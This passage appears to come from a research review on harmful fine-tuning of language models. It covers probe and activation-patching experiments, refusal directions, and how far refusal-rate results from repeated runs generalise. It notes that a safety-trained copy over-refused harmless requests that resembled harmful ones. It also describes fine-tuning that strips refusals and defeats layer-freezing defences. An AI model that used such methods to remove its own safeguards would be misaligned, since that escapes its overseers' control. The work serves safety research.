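The ability to separate the prompts comes mostly from pretraining, so finding it after fine-tuning is not evidence that much of the safety training remains. Lee and colleagues also trained probes on three pretrained models that had never had safety training. These probes scored between 0.907 and 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. This ability also does not ensure that a model refuses, since pretrained models separate the prompts nearly as well but do not refuse reliably.

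Fine-tuning changed the activations and shifted the probe's scores. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, but its original cut-off often put many prompts on the wrong side. Accuracy at that cut-off was 60% or lower (guessing would give 50%) in 49 of the 72 cases. Using benign prompts to adjust the cut-off improved accuracy in many cases and reduced it in some.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also reports that harmful fine-tuning without a defence turned the directions in activation space associated with harmfulness by an average of 54.4°, compared with 20.4° with the paper's defence. A turn of 54.4° is large, given that unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90° apart. But a direction that has turned this far still has more than half its length along the original direction, so a probe could still rank many prompts correctly.

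Lee and colleagues' second method was patching. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced one layer's output in the fine-tuned model with the same layer's output from the original, for the prompt and every word of the answer. On Llama, patching layer 12 left the refusal rate at 5% or lower, but patching layer 15 raised it to between 77% and 91%. The original model's refusal rate was 92% to 96%.

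Fine-tuning had also changed the layers above 15, but they could still turn the original model's activations into a refusal. The patch brings in everything the original model had computed up to that layer, possibly including the decision to refuse, so this result does not show that the fine-tuned model had kept what it needed to refuse. When Lee and colleagues patched in activations from a benign prompt instead, refusals stayed rare, so the effect depends on what the patch contains.

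The depth at which refusals returned was fairly consistent between seeds. In one set of runs, it was the same for all three seeds on four of the six checkpoints, although Lee and colleagues tested only every third to fifth layer and could have missed small differences. When they froze Llama's layers up to and beyond that depth, strong fine-tuning still removed refusals, which then returned at layer 27 or 28, so it would be wrong to call the original depth the place where refusals are stored.

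Some evidence also suggests that the mechanism for refusing survives fine-tuning. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a direction calculated from activations after adversarial fine-tuning. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, though the rates were slightly lower after fine-tuning on more data. On Llama, Lee and colleagues wrote the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model, but this restored few refusals of harmful requests.

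Together, the results are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning mostly breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They do not prove this, because a probe can find information that the model does not use.

### What follows if refusals collapse every time

If ten fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint all end with almost no refusals, they show that this fine-tuning easily undoes the safety training. They don't show that the safety training was "shallow" in the sense the word usually suggests, that it changed the model's outputs and little else, because training a model directly against any behaviour might remove it just as fast. A fairer test would be to train the same model equally hard against some other learned behaviour, such as answering in a certain format, and compare how quickly the two disappear. The small gap between the probes on pretrained and safety-trained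 models is better evidence for shallowness, but it comes from examining the models' internals, not from repeating the fine-tuning.

Repeatedly fine-tuning one safety-trained model gives little evidence that the safety-training method is weak in general, because the model is only one independent test of the method, however many times the researcher fine-tunes it. By the formula for *k* collapses in *k* runs, a single collapsed model gives a 95% lower limit of only 0.05 on the share of the method's models that would collapse. The six checkpoints in *Refusal Localizes* are much better evidence that strong harmful fine-tuning defeats several kinds of current safety training, but they don't support a ranking of the methods, because they also differ in size and pretraining. Even a real difference between two checkpoints may not come from the method, since the two copies that Lu and colleagues compared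 had the same safety training and lost different amounts of refusal.

Other kinds of fine-tuning also may not have the same effect. Lu and colleagues' web copy lost nearly twice as much refusal under preference training as under reinforcement learning on arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three models were fine-tuned with LoRA on Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions that Fraser and colleagues also used. Their harmfulness scores rose clearly, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but stayed far from the near-total compliance that harmful data can produce. Running more seeds on one dataset can't show how other data or training methods would affect refusals.

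A model with a refusal rate of zero may still be unable to help someone cause severe harm, because its answers may be wrong or lack the necessary detail. For example, a small model may readily explain how to make a weapon but get the chemistry wrong. This is why OpenAI's study of gpt-oss tested biology and cybersecurity skills separately from refusals.

The Dolly experiment also suggests that harm depends on more than refusals. When the researchers pruned the same three models, removing selected weights before fine-tuning, the harmfulness scores were 32% to 88% lower. The same fine-tuning can therefore lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on what the rest of the model can produce.

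### What follows if refusals survive every time

The opposite result can lead to the same four conclusions in reverse, and these need at least as much care. If a model keeps refusing after ten runs, its safety training may be hard to undo, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to change much. A researcher can check the second possibility by measuring whether the model learned its new task. In Lu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, both copies learned about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, so weaker learning does not explain why one copy kept more refusals.

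A single model that keeps its refusals is also weak evidence that the safety training method is robust. Ending pretraining on safety text gave a clear advantage on one partly pretrained model but almost none on a later checkpoint from the same pretraining run. A developer who tested only the earlier checkpoint might have expected the protection to carry over to a fully trained model.

Agreement between seeds at one fine-tuning strength does not show how often a model will refuse after stronger fine-tuning. With the layer-fixing defence in *Refusal Localizes*, Llama refused 91% to 96% of requests across three seeds at the weakest strength and at most 1% across three seeds at the strongest. If Lee and colleagues had tested only one of these strengths, their seeds would have agreed, but whether the results supported the defence would have depended on which strength they chose.

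A model can keep refusing requests after fine-tuning and still be harmful. Compared with the web copy, Lu and colleagues' safety copy also refused more requests that were harmless but resembled harmful ones, so its extra refusals reflected a broader tendency to refuse. A classifier that judged the harm in the two copies' answers found at most a weak difference between them.

A high refusal rate, even in every run, does not show how harmful a model's few remaining answers are. The closed model GPT-4o-mini still refused most of the test requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it. But after training on Dolly, some of its answers were more toxic than any they had seen from the original model, including a threat to kill someone for voting.
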